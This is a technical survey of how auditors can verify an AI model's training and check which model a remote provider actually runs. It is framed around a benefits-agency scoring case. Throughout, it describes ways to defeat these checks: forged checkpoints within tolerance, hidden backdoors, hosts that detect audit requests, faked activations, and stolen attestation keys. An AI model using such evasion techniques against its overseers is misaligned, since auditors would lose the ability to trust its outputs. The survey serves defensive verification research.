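In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a training record that a verifier could partly re-run. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. They reasoned that a thief who had only the final weights would need at least as much computation to fake a believable training history as to train a model.

The trainer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, at regular intervals. It also records which training examples each step used, the hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then signs and timestamps the record. The verifier does the following:

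1. It tests whether the starting weights look random.
2. In each pass through the training data, it finds the largest jumps between one checkpoint and the next.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of those jumps and repeats the training steps up to the next one.
4. It accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint.

The verifier can't demand an exact match because graphics processors (GPUs) introduce small random differences, which grow as training continues. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the new model ended up about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model. When they repeated only short segments, the results stayed much closer to the original. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the training data was often enough, and many developers do that anyway, so the record needed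 little extra storage. The larger of their two test models was ResNet-50, an image classifier.

Forgers can exploit the verifier's tolerance. Suppose the verifier accepts any difference below 0.1, and a thief has stolen the final weights. The thief invents a starting point, draws a straight line from there to the stolen weights, and places fake checkpoints along it at intervals of 0.05. The thief then doctors the training examples so that training on them hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint, the resulting weights are about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, so the segment passes.

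Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could defeat this attack, which another team had published, by requiring more frequent checkpoints and a smaller tolerance. But they also built attacks that needed less computation and worked whatever settings the verifier chose. One weakness was that checking the largest jumps let a forger decide which segments the verifier would see. They concluded that proving this kind of check secure would require a better theory of how noise affects training.

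*SciCheck* (2026) prevents the forger from controlling which segments are checked. At the end of each pass, the trainer hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier picks segments only after that, using a random value that didn't exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

Random checks rarely catch a single change. If the verifier repeats 50 of a training run's 1,000 segments, chosen at random, a trainer who added undisclosed data to one segment would go undetected 95% of the time.

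### Tying the training to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, addressed a stronger adversary, a trainer that trained the model but lies about the data. The trainer can use more computing power on the lie than it used on the training.

Their first defence is to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers directly. The trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes to a short number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one character of one example produces a completely different order. The trainer therefore can't begin from convenient weights, or design examples to push the weights in a particular direction, because it has to fix the data before it knows the starting weights. The rule should also make the backdoor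 of Goldwasser and colleagues much harder to plant, because the trainer could try many seeds but couldn't write the random numbers itself.

The second defence uses the fact that language models fit the text they have just trained on unusually well and then gradually forget it. For each segment, the verifier takes 1% of the examples and measures how well the checkpoints before and after it predict them. A real checkpoint shows a jump on its own segment's examples, which is missing from checkpoints invented by drawing a straight line between two models. Together with the seed check, this takes about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training, plus the computing needed to repeat any segment that looks suspicious. Choi and colleagues tested it on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained themselves, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters.

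The verifier can't run this memory test on data that the trainer never declared. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% more data to one of 18 segments. The memory test missed it, but the weights moved suspiciously far during that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the tampering. The added data came to about 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly 60 times the total in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't detect the small additions that are enough to plant a backdoor.

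The seed rule also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the trainer doesn't have the data in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so for many current models the method could cover only the earlier stages of training.

### Exact repeats in 2026

If a training run can be repeated exactly, checkers don't have to allow for small differences that a forger could exploit. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a billion-parameter language model whose entire training run can be repeated bit for bit, on ordinary processors as well as on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Its developers released the training data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can re-run any part of the training on a home computer, and volunteers could divide the parts among themselves. The main matrix multiplications ran several times slower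 than in standard software, which would be a serious drawback for a large commercial model.

Exact repetition has less overhead in fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way for a customer to check a company it has hired to fine-tune a model. Training steps took 9–11% longer in the main tests, with almost no effect on accuracy. In short runs of 300 steps each, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 recorded steps matched exactly when repeated.

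Some researchers still prefer a tolerance, because it lets the trainer and the verifier use different hardware without slowing the training. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. A tolerance is more practical today, but it again lets attackers hide some changes within it.

Exact repeats don't fix the sampling problem, because ruling out a single altered segment still requires repeating the whole run, which few auditors could afford for a large language model. The benefits agency's model only scores application forms and is probably small, so an auditor might be able to repeat all of its training in an afternoon. Getting permission to see the past applicants' records would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests protecting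 secrets of this kind by doing the repeats in a data centre that both sides trust.

### Proofs that reveal no data

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the auditor check every step without seeing anyone's records. As *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains, the vendor could publish a commitment to its training data and then prove that a public training algorithm, run on that data, produced the model. The auditor would check the proof without repeating any of the training. The data can stay secret, but the vendor has to disclose the training method so that the auditor knows what the proof covers.

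The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an extension called ZkAudit that lets auditors later ask questions about the committed data and get answers with proofs attached. For example, an auditor could ask how many past applications from one postcode were labelled "refuse" and compare the answer with the agency's own figures.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. Jia and colleagues trained their models for 78,000 steps, which would take more than two years to prove at Kaizen's speed. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

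Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving something easier. The vendor commits to a finished model, the auditor then picks some test text, and the vendor proves how well the model scores on it. The main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model, though this figure comes from benchmarks of separate operations, not a complete proof. The result depends only on the finished model, so it doesn't show which data the vendor trained it on. A model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

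### Trusting the hardware instead

With attested hardware, the auditor relies on the chip maker rather than on a proof. The chip isolates the training program from the rest of the machine and signs a report that identifies the program but not the data, so the program must also hash the training data it reads and the weights it produces. *PAL*M* (2026), which applies attestation to large generative models, explains that Intel's version of the signed report can include values that the program adds while it runs.

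Until recently, this protection mostly covered only the main processor, but nearly all training happens on GPUs. NVIDIA's newer GPUs support it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and produces a signed report for each kind of chip.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) offers a compromise for trainers with older GPUs. It keeps the random numbers, the model's weights and the checking program inside a protected processor, and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. The processor then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to check it. Keeping the random numbers in the processor also blocks the method Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide their backdoor. All of these designs fail if someone extracts the chip's signing key.

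| Method | What the verifier does | Main cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | Repeats the largest jumps, within a tolerance | Storing checkpoints; repeating segments | ResNet-50 |
| Proof of training data | Tests memory of 1% of the data; repeats suspicious segments | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus repeats | 1 billion parameters |
| Exact repeats | Repeats any segment and demands identical weights | Slower training, by about 10% or by several times | 1 billion parameters from scratch; 14 billion for fine-tuning |
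| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Checks a proof | About 15 minutes per step in Kaizen | VGG-11 in Kaizen |
| Attested hardware | Checks a chip's signature and the hashes it covers | Newer GPUs, or spot checks on older ones | Designs aimed at large generative models |

For the benefits agency, repeating the whole training run exactly is the best of these options, because it leaves no segments unchecked and doesn't depend on a chip maker. For a large language model, the realistic options in 2026 are spot checks, which can miss 250 documents, and attested hardware.

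### A true record of poisoned data

All of these methods can work perfectly on a poisoned dataset, just as a log preserves a doctored income. If someone relabelled past applications according to the applicant's postcode before the vendor hashed its training data, each method would correctly show that the vendor trained the model on the relabelled records.

Committing to a dataset with a hash doesn't reveal where the data came from either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found missing or ambiguous licences and credits across widely used text collections. A vendor could commit to such a collection and prove that it used every word, without anyone knowing who wrote the text.

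*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a sampling method that can provide evidence that particular data was not used in training. If one office had falsified its records for a year, the vendor could use a method like this to show that the model wasn't trained on them, but only after someone had discovered the falsification.

The training record becomes more useful once investigators know of a trigger phrase, because they can search the exact training data for it, find out who supplied those documents, and identify other models trained on them. The vendor can't then swap in a cleaner dataset, because its hash wouldn't match. In the applicant's case, an auditor could remove the relabelled applications, train the model again and see whether her score rises above 0.70. The auditor would need several runs with different random seeds to be sure, since a score so close to the threshold might cross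 it by chance.

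## How can customers check which model a remote provider is running?

Even if the benefits agency has the vendor's signed weights, an exact rebuild of the quantized copy and a full record of the training, the cloud host could still load a different file. The agency sends an application form over the internet and gets back a number. If the number is 0.69 instead of 0.74, the agency cannot directly tell whether the approved model computed it.

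A host can save money in many ways that customers don't see. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several: running a smaller model at busy times, quantizing the weights, skipping some of the model's layers, cutting long inputs short, allowing less reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Hosts also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

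Most research on this problem concerns language models, which customers usually reach through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Some of the checks are easier for the agency's scoring model because it is simpler.

### Models sold under other names

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without disclosing where they send the requests. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the paper was written.

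The team tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in total. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model chosen prompts and compares the replies with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a free model with nine billion parameters, and one of the two charged the full official price.

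To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that ran the advertised model and three that ran a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so these errors are unlikely to explain most of the eleven failures.

Zhang and colleagues are less certain about which models the services used. The endpoints that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, a much smaller gap than expected for such a small model. They suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests. The services may instead have used a stronger model that LLMmap couldn't identify because it wasn't in the tool's database. The team treats a fingerprint as supporting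 evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and draws no conclusion about the operators' intent.

A service with a matching fingerprint can still perform much worse than the official API. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow services, even though all three had the right fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues guess that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would save money and leave its style unchanged.

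### Comparing samples of answers

Fingerprints distinguish different models better than they distinguish a model from a version of itself that is slightly cheaper to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 training samples from each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart. Quantization slightly changes the probabilities of many words, but the classifiers could not detect a change in style.

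Simpler checks did no better. A model will often name its developer when asked, but a host can add a hidden instruction to claim another name. Fewer than 5% of direct questions about a model's size or precision got a reliable answer. Benchmark scores barely distinguished Llama 3 70B from its 8-bit copy, with the original scoring 78.17% on a general knowledge test and the copy 77.84%.

A more sensitive method treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

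MMD² = (average similarity between two host answers) + (average similarity between two trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a host answer and a trusted answer)

Suppose two answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average, but a host answer and a trusted answer share only 9. The auditor adds the averages for the two sources and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the result would be near zero. To test whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor randomly splits all the answers into two groups and recomputes the figure, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

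Cai and colleagues found that this test detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the host used the quantized copy for only 20% of requests and the real model for the rest, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest host.

Tests can also flag honest providers. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that an MMD test flagged one company's copy of the model Mistral every time. The company's software was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers restored the space, the test mostly stopped flagging the model.

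### Hosts that recognise a test

A host can also try to identify which requests are tests and send only those to the real model. It can easily spot well-known benchmark questions by comparing each request with a stored list. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* cites Volkswagen as a precedent, because software in its cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

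Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test (RUT) to avoid this. It uses ordinary prompts from real users and sends each one to the host only once:

1. The auditor gets one answer from the host and 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy.
2. It scores each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to fall.
3. It notes where the host's answer ranks among the other 100.
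4. It repeats this for 100 prompts.

If the host runs the same model, its answer is as likely to rank 5th as 50th or 95th, so the ranks should be spread evenly. The ranks from a different model will tend to cluster.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often RUT caught a host, averaged over every mix from no substitution to complete substitution. It caught 4-bit copies of three models 39% to 64% of the time, and hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety training at least 86% of the time. It caught 8-bit copies of two of the models about 5% of the time, no higher than its rate of false alarms. They didn't test RUT against a host that knows the method and sends suspicious-looking prompts to the real model. The auditor also needs its own copy of the weights and has to generate 10,000 answers with it for every test.

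*Ventor-QTest*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent, doesn't require a local copy, only a trusted service that reports the probability of each possible next token, such as the developer's own API. The auditor sends the host 600 requests using 12 fixed prompts, asking for one token each time, and then compares how often the host returns each token with the probabilities from the trusted service.

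The team tried this on seven services that offered a DeepSeek model. The official one passed, and all six third-party services failed. A failure shows that the service's answers differed on those 12 prompts at that time, but not whether the host had quantized the model, used an older version or just configured its software differently.

An average can also hide a host's occasional use of a worse model, so Wu and colleagues added 20 long answers of 500 tokens from each service and looked at the most unusual ones. The service with the smallest typical deviation had one of the largest extreme deviations. But these long tests need 10,000 further requests to the trusted service. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a host able to recognise every audit request would pass both parts of the audit.

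Like random spot checks, these tests would miss a host that used the wrong model only for the benefits applicant.

### Re-running real answers

If a host can recognise tests, the agency can choose which answers to check after the host has returned them. It could keep every application form and score, pick some at random at the end of the month, and recompute the scores on its own copy of the approved model. It could also recompute any decision that someone appeals. If the host returned 0.69 and the approved model gives 0.74, rounding differences could not plausibly explain the gap.

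Language models are harder to re-run because they choose words partly at random. Even with the random choices switched off, results can vary. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on one large model, produced 80 different answers. The variation comes from rounding, which changes with the order in which numbers are added. That order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling.

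Karvonen and colleagues built Token-DiFR to separate rounding from cheating. It relies on the fact that computers produce "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed. The host and the checker use the same seed, so they should make the same random choices. Many hosts pick each token by taking the model's score for every possible token, adding random noise, and choosing the highest total:

total for a token = model's score + temperature × noise

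The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose it is 1, the model scores "income" at 2.0 and "earnings" at 1.5, and the shared seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the host should write "earnings". If it wrote "income" instead, its choice was 0.3 behind. A gap of 0.001 could easily come from rounding, but a run of larger gaps suggests a different model or different settings.

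The checker can feed the whole text to its own copy of the model in one pass, which typically handles three to five times as many tokens a second as writing the answer again token by token. Honest hosts and checkers agreed on over 98% of tokens. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR detected a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. A subtler change, storing only the host's intermediate results in 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect.

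Those results apply to a host that cheats consistently, which the method detects by averaging over many tokens. Someone who alters a single word leaves one large gap among hundreds of zeros, and the average may hardly move. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped detect occasional errors. An auditor looking into one disputed answer should therefore examine the largest gap as well as the average. The customer should also choose the seed, because a host that chose it could try seeds until the real model produced the answer it wanted.

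Hosts don't always let customers set a seed. Customers can instead request answers at temperature zero, where sampling is not random and the host should always pick the model's most probable token. But a dishonest host could run the real model only for those requests.

### Recording what happened inside the model

Tokens are a coarse signal, because a quantized model usually picks the same token as the original. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally, differ from the original's at every step. TOPLOC, an earlier method, has the host record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and send them with the answer in compressed form. A checker with the weights runs the same text through the model and compares its activations with the host's record.

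Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides generate from a shared seed. The projection turns thousands of activations into a handful of numbers and roughly preserves the distances between activation vectors. The method detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, and the host had to send 25–75% less data than with TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and they also say that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to catch quantization.

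Both methods can miss one kind of tampering. A host could write any answer it liked, run that text through the real model, and send the resulting activations. The check would pass because the activations do belong to the text. This saves no money, so a host that only wanted to cut costs would have no reason to try it, but an insider who wanted to change one person's answer might. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining activations with Token-DiFR, which tests whether the model would have chosen those words.

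### Exact re-runs

As with rebuilt models and repeated training, an adversary can hide changes that fall within the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the tolerance is often unnecessary. A checker who knows enough about how the original run was carried out can reproduce its result exactly with common serving software, as long as the software avoids certain operations whose order isn't fixed. The host doesn't need to switch on the slower settings that force identical results.

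The checker doesn't need the same hardware as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs and used it to reproduce language-model runs bit for bit. Rounding errors depend on the software and hardware that produced them, so they become evidence of what the provider ran. Requiring an exact match could also expose things that a check with a tolerance would miss, such as messages hidden in the choice of words, or extra work that the host ran alongside a customer's request without reporting it.

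*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic (2026)* takes another approach to the same goal. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so a model that uses only whole numbers gives identical results on different machines. The paper demonstrates this on honest machines but states that it has not yet produced a method for catching a dishonest one. Checking still requires repeating the computation, so this approach suits spot checks better than checks on every answer.

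Every method that re-runs a model requires the checker to hold the weights. A customer whose host serves an open model can download them, and a developer can use its own copy to check a company it has hired to serve its model. But a customer who buys access to a closed model from its developer can't re-run it. If the benefits vendor refused to give the agency its weights, the agency would have to ask the vendor to re-run the host's decisions, or appoint an auditor whom the vendor trusted with the weights.

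### Signed answers

Re-running shows that an answer was wrong, but the host can claim that someone changed the answer on the way. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an extension to existing APIs that would settle such disputes. The customer's software adds a field to its request asking for a signed answer. The host hashes the request and the response, then signs the two hashes together. Anyone with the host's public key can then check that this response belongs to this request. If the request requires a signature, a host that can't provide one has to return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

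Language models often send their answers in pieces. Guan links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request, so the customer can tell if someone dropped, reordered or cut off part of the answer. Some changes on the way are legitimate. For example, a company's gateway can add a standard instruction to each request or black out personal details in the response. In *AEX*, the gateway signs a receipt for each change that links the hash from before the change to the hash from after it, and the customer decides which gateways to trust.

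The signature doesn't prove which model ran, as Guan acknowledges. A host could run a smaller model, get 0.69, and sign that result. The signature also doesn't rule out hidden instructions. *AEX* is a prototype that its designer has tested in simulation.

Signatures are still useful alongside re-runs. If the host signed an output of 0.69 for the applicant's form and the approved weights give 0.74, the agency can show both to a tribunal, and the host can't blame the network for the difference.

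### Asking the hardware

A customer who can't get the weights may be able to rely on a chip in the host's server. The earlier sections described how such a chip can sign a report of the software it has loaded. To check a model that is already in service, the process goes like this:

1. **Publish.** The developer publishes the hashes of the approved serving program and the approved weights.
2. **Measure.** When the server starts, the chip hashes the program as it loads. The program then hashes the weights before using them.
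3. **Sign.** The customer sends a new random number. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, which stops the host from reusing an old report, and with a public key that the program has just created.
4. **Compare.** The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. **Send.** The customer encrypts the request with the program's public key.

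The last step is easy to overlook, but without it a host could keep one server running the claimed model to produce reports and send customers' requests to another.

Comparing hashes is only useful if someone has examined the files they were computed from. Cai and colleagues say that the serving software should be open source, and that customers need a reliable way to get the right hashes for a model. Publishing a hash of secret weights doesn't reveal them, so the method also works for closed models. The customer then learns only that the host is running the file the developer named. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* also uses protected hardware, but to run the checking program itself on the provider's side, where it can read weights that customers can't.

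The protection slows the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced 943 tokens a second and the ordinary one 971, a loss of about 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%. The method requires the provider to have suitable chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

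Apple uses this idea at large scale in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for each release and records its hash in an append-only transparency log. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose signed reports match a release in the log, so it wouldn't use a server whose software Apple had secretly modified. Outside researchers can inspect the published releases. Customers still have to trust Apple's hardware, and Apple also makes the phone that does the checking.

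### Attacks on the hardware

Hardware attestation is vulnerable because the provider being checked usually owns the machine. In autumn 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attack it by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, where the board could watch or redirect the encrypted data passing through. One group, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, built its board for about $50 and named the attack Battering RAM.

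TEE.fail, an attack by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company, did the most damage to attestation. It worked on the current generation of memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address the same way, and the researchers recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports by watching for these patterns. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't protected at all. The researchers also used their keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because it relies on the processor beside them.

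Intel and AMD replied that their designs are not meant to resist physical attacks like these. That is reasonable if the customer is worried about a remote hacker or another customer on the same machine, but it doesn't help an agency that suspects the host itself. The attack takes skill and some time alone with a server. But a host needs to succeed only once if customers don't check which machine signed a report, because a single stolen key can sign reports for software running anywhere. An agency that relies on attestation should therefore ask who can physically reach the servers, and ideally have someone other than the host guard them.

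An attacker can also alter the evidence before the chip signs it. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations (2023)*, from the research organisation MITRE, compares attestation to a criminal investigation, in which the police must account for everyone who handled an exhibit. Large systems rarely measure everything in one step. In the paper's example, a trusted program deep in the operating system measures a virus checker, and the virus checker measures the rest of the system. The results pass from one program to another before reaching the person who requested them.

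If the trusted program finds that the virus checker is corrupted and passes its unsigned finding through it, the virus checker can replace the finding with a clean result. The person at the other end knows in advance which measurements should arrive and in what order, so they would notice a missing measurement but not a changed value. To prevent this, each program signs its result, where possible, before passing it on. The MITRE paper gives a procedure that finds every point where tampering is possible and rearranges the process to leave as few of them as it can. For an AI server, the finding most at risk is the hash of the weights, which a program usually computes after the chip has finished measuring.

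### Proofs that the model ran

A customer who trusts neither the host nor a chip maker can ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from the weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack (2026)* describes the usual procedure, in which the provider keeps its weights secret but publishes the model's design. According to the paper, a provider can exploit an overlooked weakness by committing to weights that take hardly any computation to run.

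The proofs are small and quick to check but very slow to make:

| System | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per token, plus 986 seconds for the commitment |
| FlashProve | Large language models | Per GPU, 71–93 times as long as an eight-GPU server takes to read the same text |
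| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for a proof that samples the computation |

The figures come from different machines, so they are more useful for judging the scale of the problem than for ranking the systems. At 803 seconds per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

Arithmetic is a difficulty as well as speed. Song explains that most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the underlying mathematics requires it, while real servers use ordinary rounded arithmetic. On a long answer, the two versions can produce different words, in which case an honest host would be unable to prove its own answer.

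FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November, lets the host run its normal software and record what happens. The host then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct, within the rounding error expected for each one. In tests on five models, the check never rejected a step that the host had run honestly. An ordinary processor checked an 8-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds. The newest and fastest version still lacks a finished mathematical proof that it keeps the weights secret.

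Checking only random samples can let some tampering through. By default, the system tolerates a response in which just under half of the computation is wrong, or just under half of the words break the sampling rule. If half is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 0.5^105, so small that even 2^64 attempts to cheat would almost certainly fail. To reduce the tolerance to 10% with the same assurance, the host needs 691 samples, since 0.9^691 is about as small. It takes that many from each of three separate groups, so the total rises from 315 to 2,073 and the proof takes about 6.6 times as long.

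These defaults suit a customer who fears getting a cheaper model, because replacing the model makes nearly every step wrong. They don't suit the applicant, because changing "approve" to "refuse" takes only one word, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system isn't designed to catch.

Another way to save time is to give proper proofs for only some of the answers. In *IMMACULATE (2026)*, an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and tells the provider which answers to prove only after receiving them, so the provider can't treat those requests specially. The provider proves how far each of these answers lies from what the full-precision model would have given, without having to reproduce its arithmetic exactly, and the auditor looks for a suspicious pattern over many requests. As with other spot checks, a provider that cheated only one customer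 would probably go undetected.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be most practical for proving a single disputed answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs make sense for audits on demand and that methods that need less computing suit continuous checking. Fifteen minutes of computing per word is too slow for a chatbot, but a tribunal could easily wait that long for one score from a 13-billion-parameter model, and the agency's model is probably far smaller. The host would need to have committed to the approved weights before the dispute, and the tribunal would need a signed record of the application form so that the host couldn't prove the score of a different form.

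### Choosing a method

The benefits agency should probably insist on getting the weights, have the host sign every score together with a hash of the form, and re-run a random sample of decisions each month, along with every decision that someone appeals. This needs no special chips, and the results are hard to dispute because a small scoring model gives practically the same answer every time. If the vendor won't share the weights, the agency could require a proof for each appealed decision or rely on attestation, which is more convenient but weaker. The agency could still misreport the results of its re-runs, so a tribunal or outside auditor should also be able to order one.

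Customers of large closed models have fewer choices. They can look for signs in the answers that the provider has swapped in a different model, or rely on attestation if the provider offers it.

| Method | What the customer must have or trust | Cost | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (LLMmap) | A database of known models | A few prompts | Quantized copies; the right model with less reasoning; hosts that recognise the prompts |
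| Statistical tests (MMD, RUT, Ventor-QTest) | A trusted copy of the model, or a trusted service that reports probabilities | Hundreds of requests, and up to 10,000 reference runs or requests | Many 8-bit copies; mixing; a change to one person's answer |
| Token-DiFR | The weights and a shared seed | One pass through the model for each answer checked | Answers nobody re-runs; very small changes of settings; a single altered word, if the checker looks only at averages |
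| Activation records (TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR) | The weights | One pass, plus a little extra data from the host | Text that the host wrote itself and then ran through the real model |
| Exact re-runs | The weights and a detailed record of the original run | Repeating the computation | Answers nobody re-runs |
| Signed answers (AEX) | The signer | Hashing and one signature | The wrong model, if the signer ran it |
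| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the published hashes and whoever guards the servers | About 3% on a busy server, 15% on a quiet one | Anything signed with a stolen key; evidence altered before signing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a full answer | A commitment to the right weights | Roughly 13 to 44 minutes per token for 7–13 billion parameters | Faults in the committed weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a sample | The same | 450 seconds for a very small language model | By default, errors in just under half of the computation or the words |

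## How can the inputs to a decision be traced to their source?

Suppose the benefits agency has the approved weights and a host that signs every score. The applicant appeals, and the agency re-runs her case and gets the same 0.61 that the host signed. The model, the settings and the log are all in order, but the refusal is wrong because the model was given a monthly income of 2,400 and she earns 1,400. To find the error, someone has to trace the 2,400 back to where it replaced the 1,400.

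### Three moments when the income can change

Her pay figure goes from her employer to the tax office, then to the agency's case file, and finally into the model.

An input may be false from the moment somebody first records it. For example, a payroll clerk might wrongly enter a worker's pay as 2,400, and the employer might report that figure to the tax office. All the later records would then agree, so comparing the tax office's log with the agency's would not reveal the error. The worker's payslip might not reveal it either, since it may come from the same payroll entry. Her bank statement would, because it shows the money that reached her account.

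The figure can also change in transit. Suppose the tax office sends 1,400, but a program that passes data between the two offices delivers 2,400, so the two logs don't match. If the tax office signs the figure, the agency's software can reject an altered one on arrival. The signature has to cover her reference number and the month as well as the amount, or someone could substitute a signed 2,400 that belongs to another person. A signature added on sending doesn't protect against an earlier edit to the tax office's database. The employer's copy of its report or an append-only log at the tax office would expose that edit.

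A change between the check and the use is easier to overlook. On Monday the agency receives the signed figure of 1,400, verifies the signature and copies the number into the case file. On Wednesday somebody changes the number in the file to 2,400, and on Thursday the model reads the changed number. The agency's log correctly records that the income passed its check. To expose the edit, an investigator needs a record of what the model read, such as the hash of the form that the host signs together with the score. The investigator can then compare that form with the figure the tax office signed. The agency could prevent most edits of this kind by sending the signed figure to the program that runs the model and having the program verify the signature just before it computes the score.

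### Records that cross organisations

Each of these comparisons needs records from more than one organisation. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed collecting such records systematically, so that an investigator could see the whole chain of data behind a decision and everything the decision then set off. For each transfer, the record could include:

- which organisation supplied the data and which received it;
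- how each of them processed and used it;
- how the system was configured, and what staff did;
- any conditions on the data, such as consent for one purpose only.

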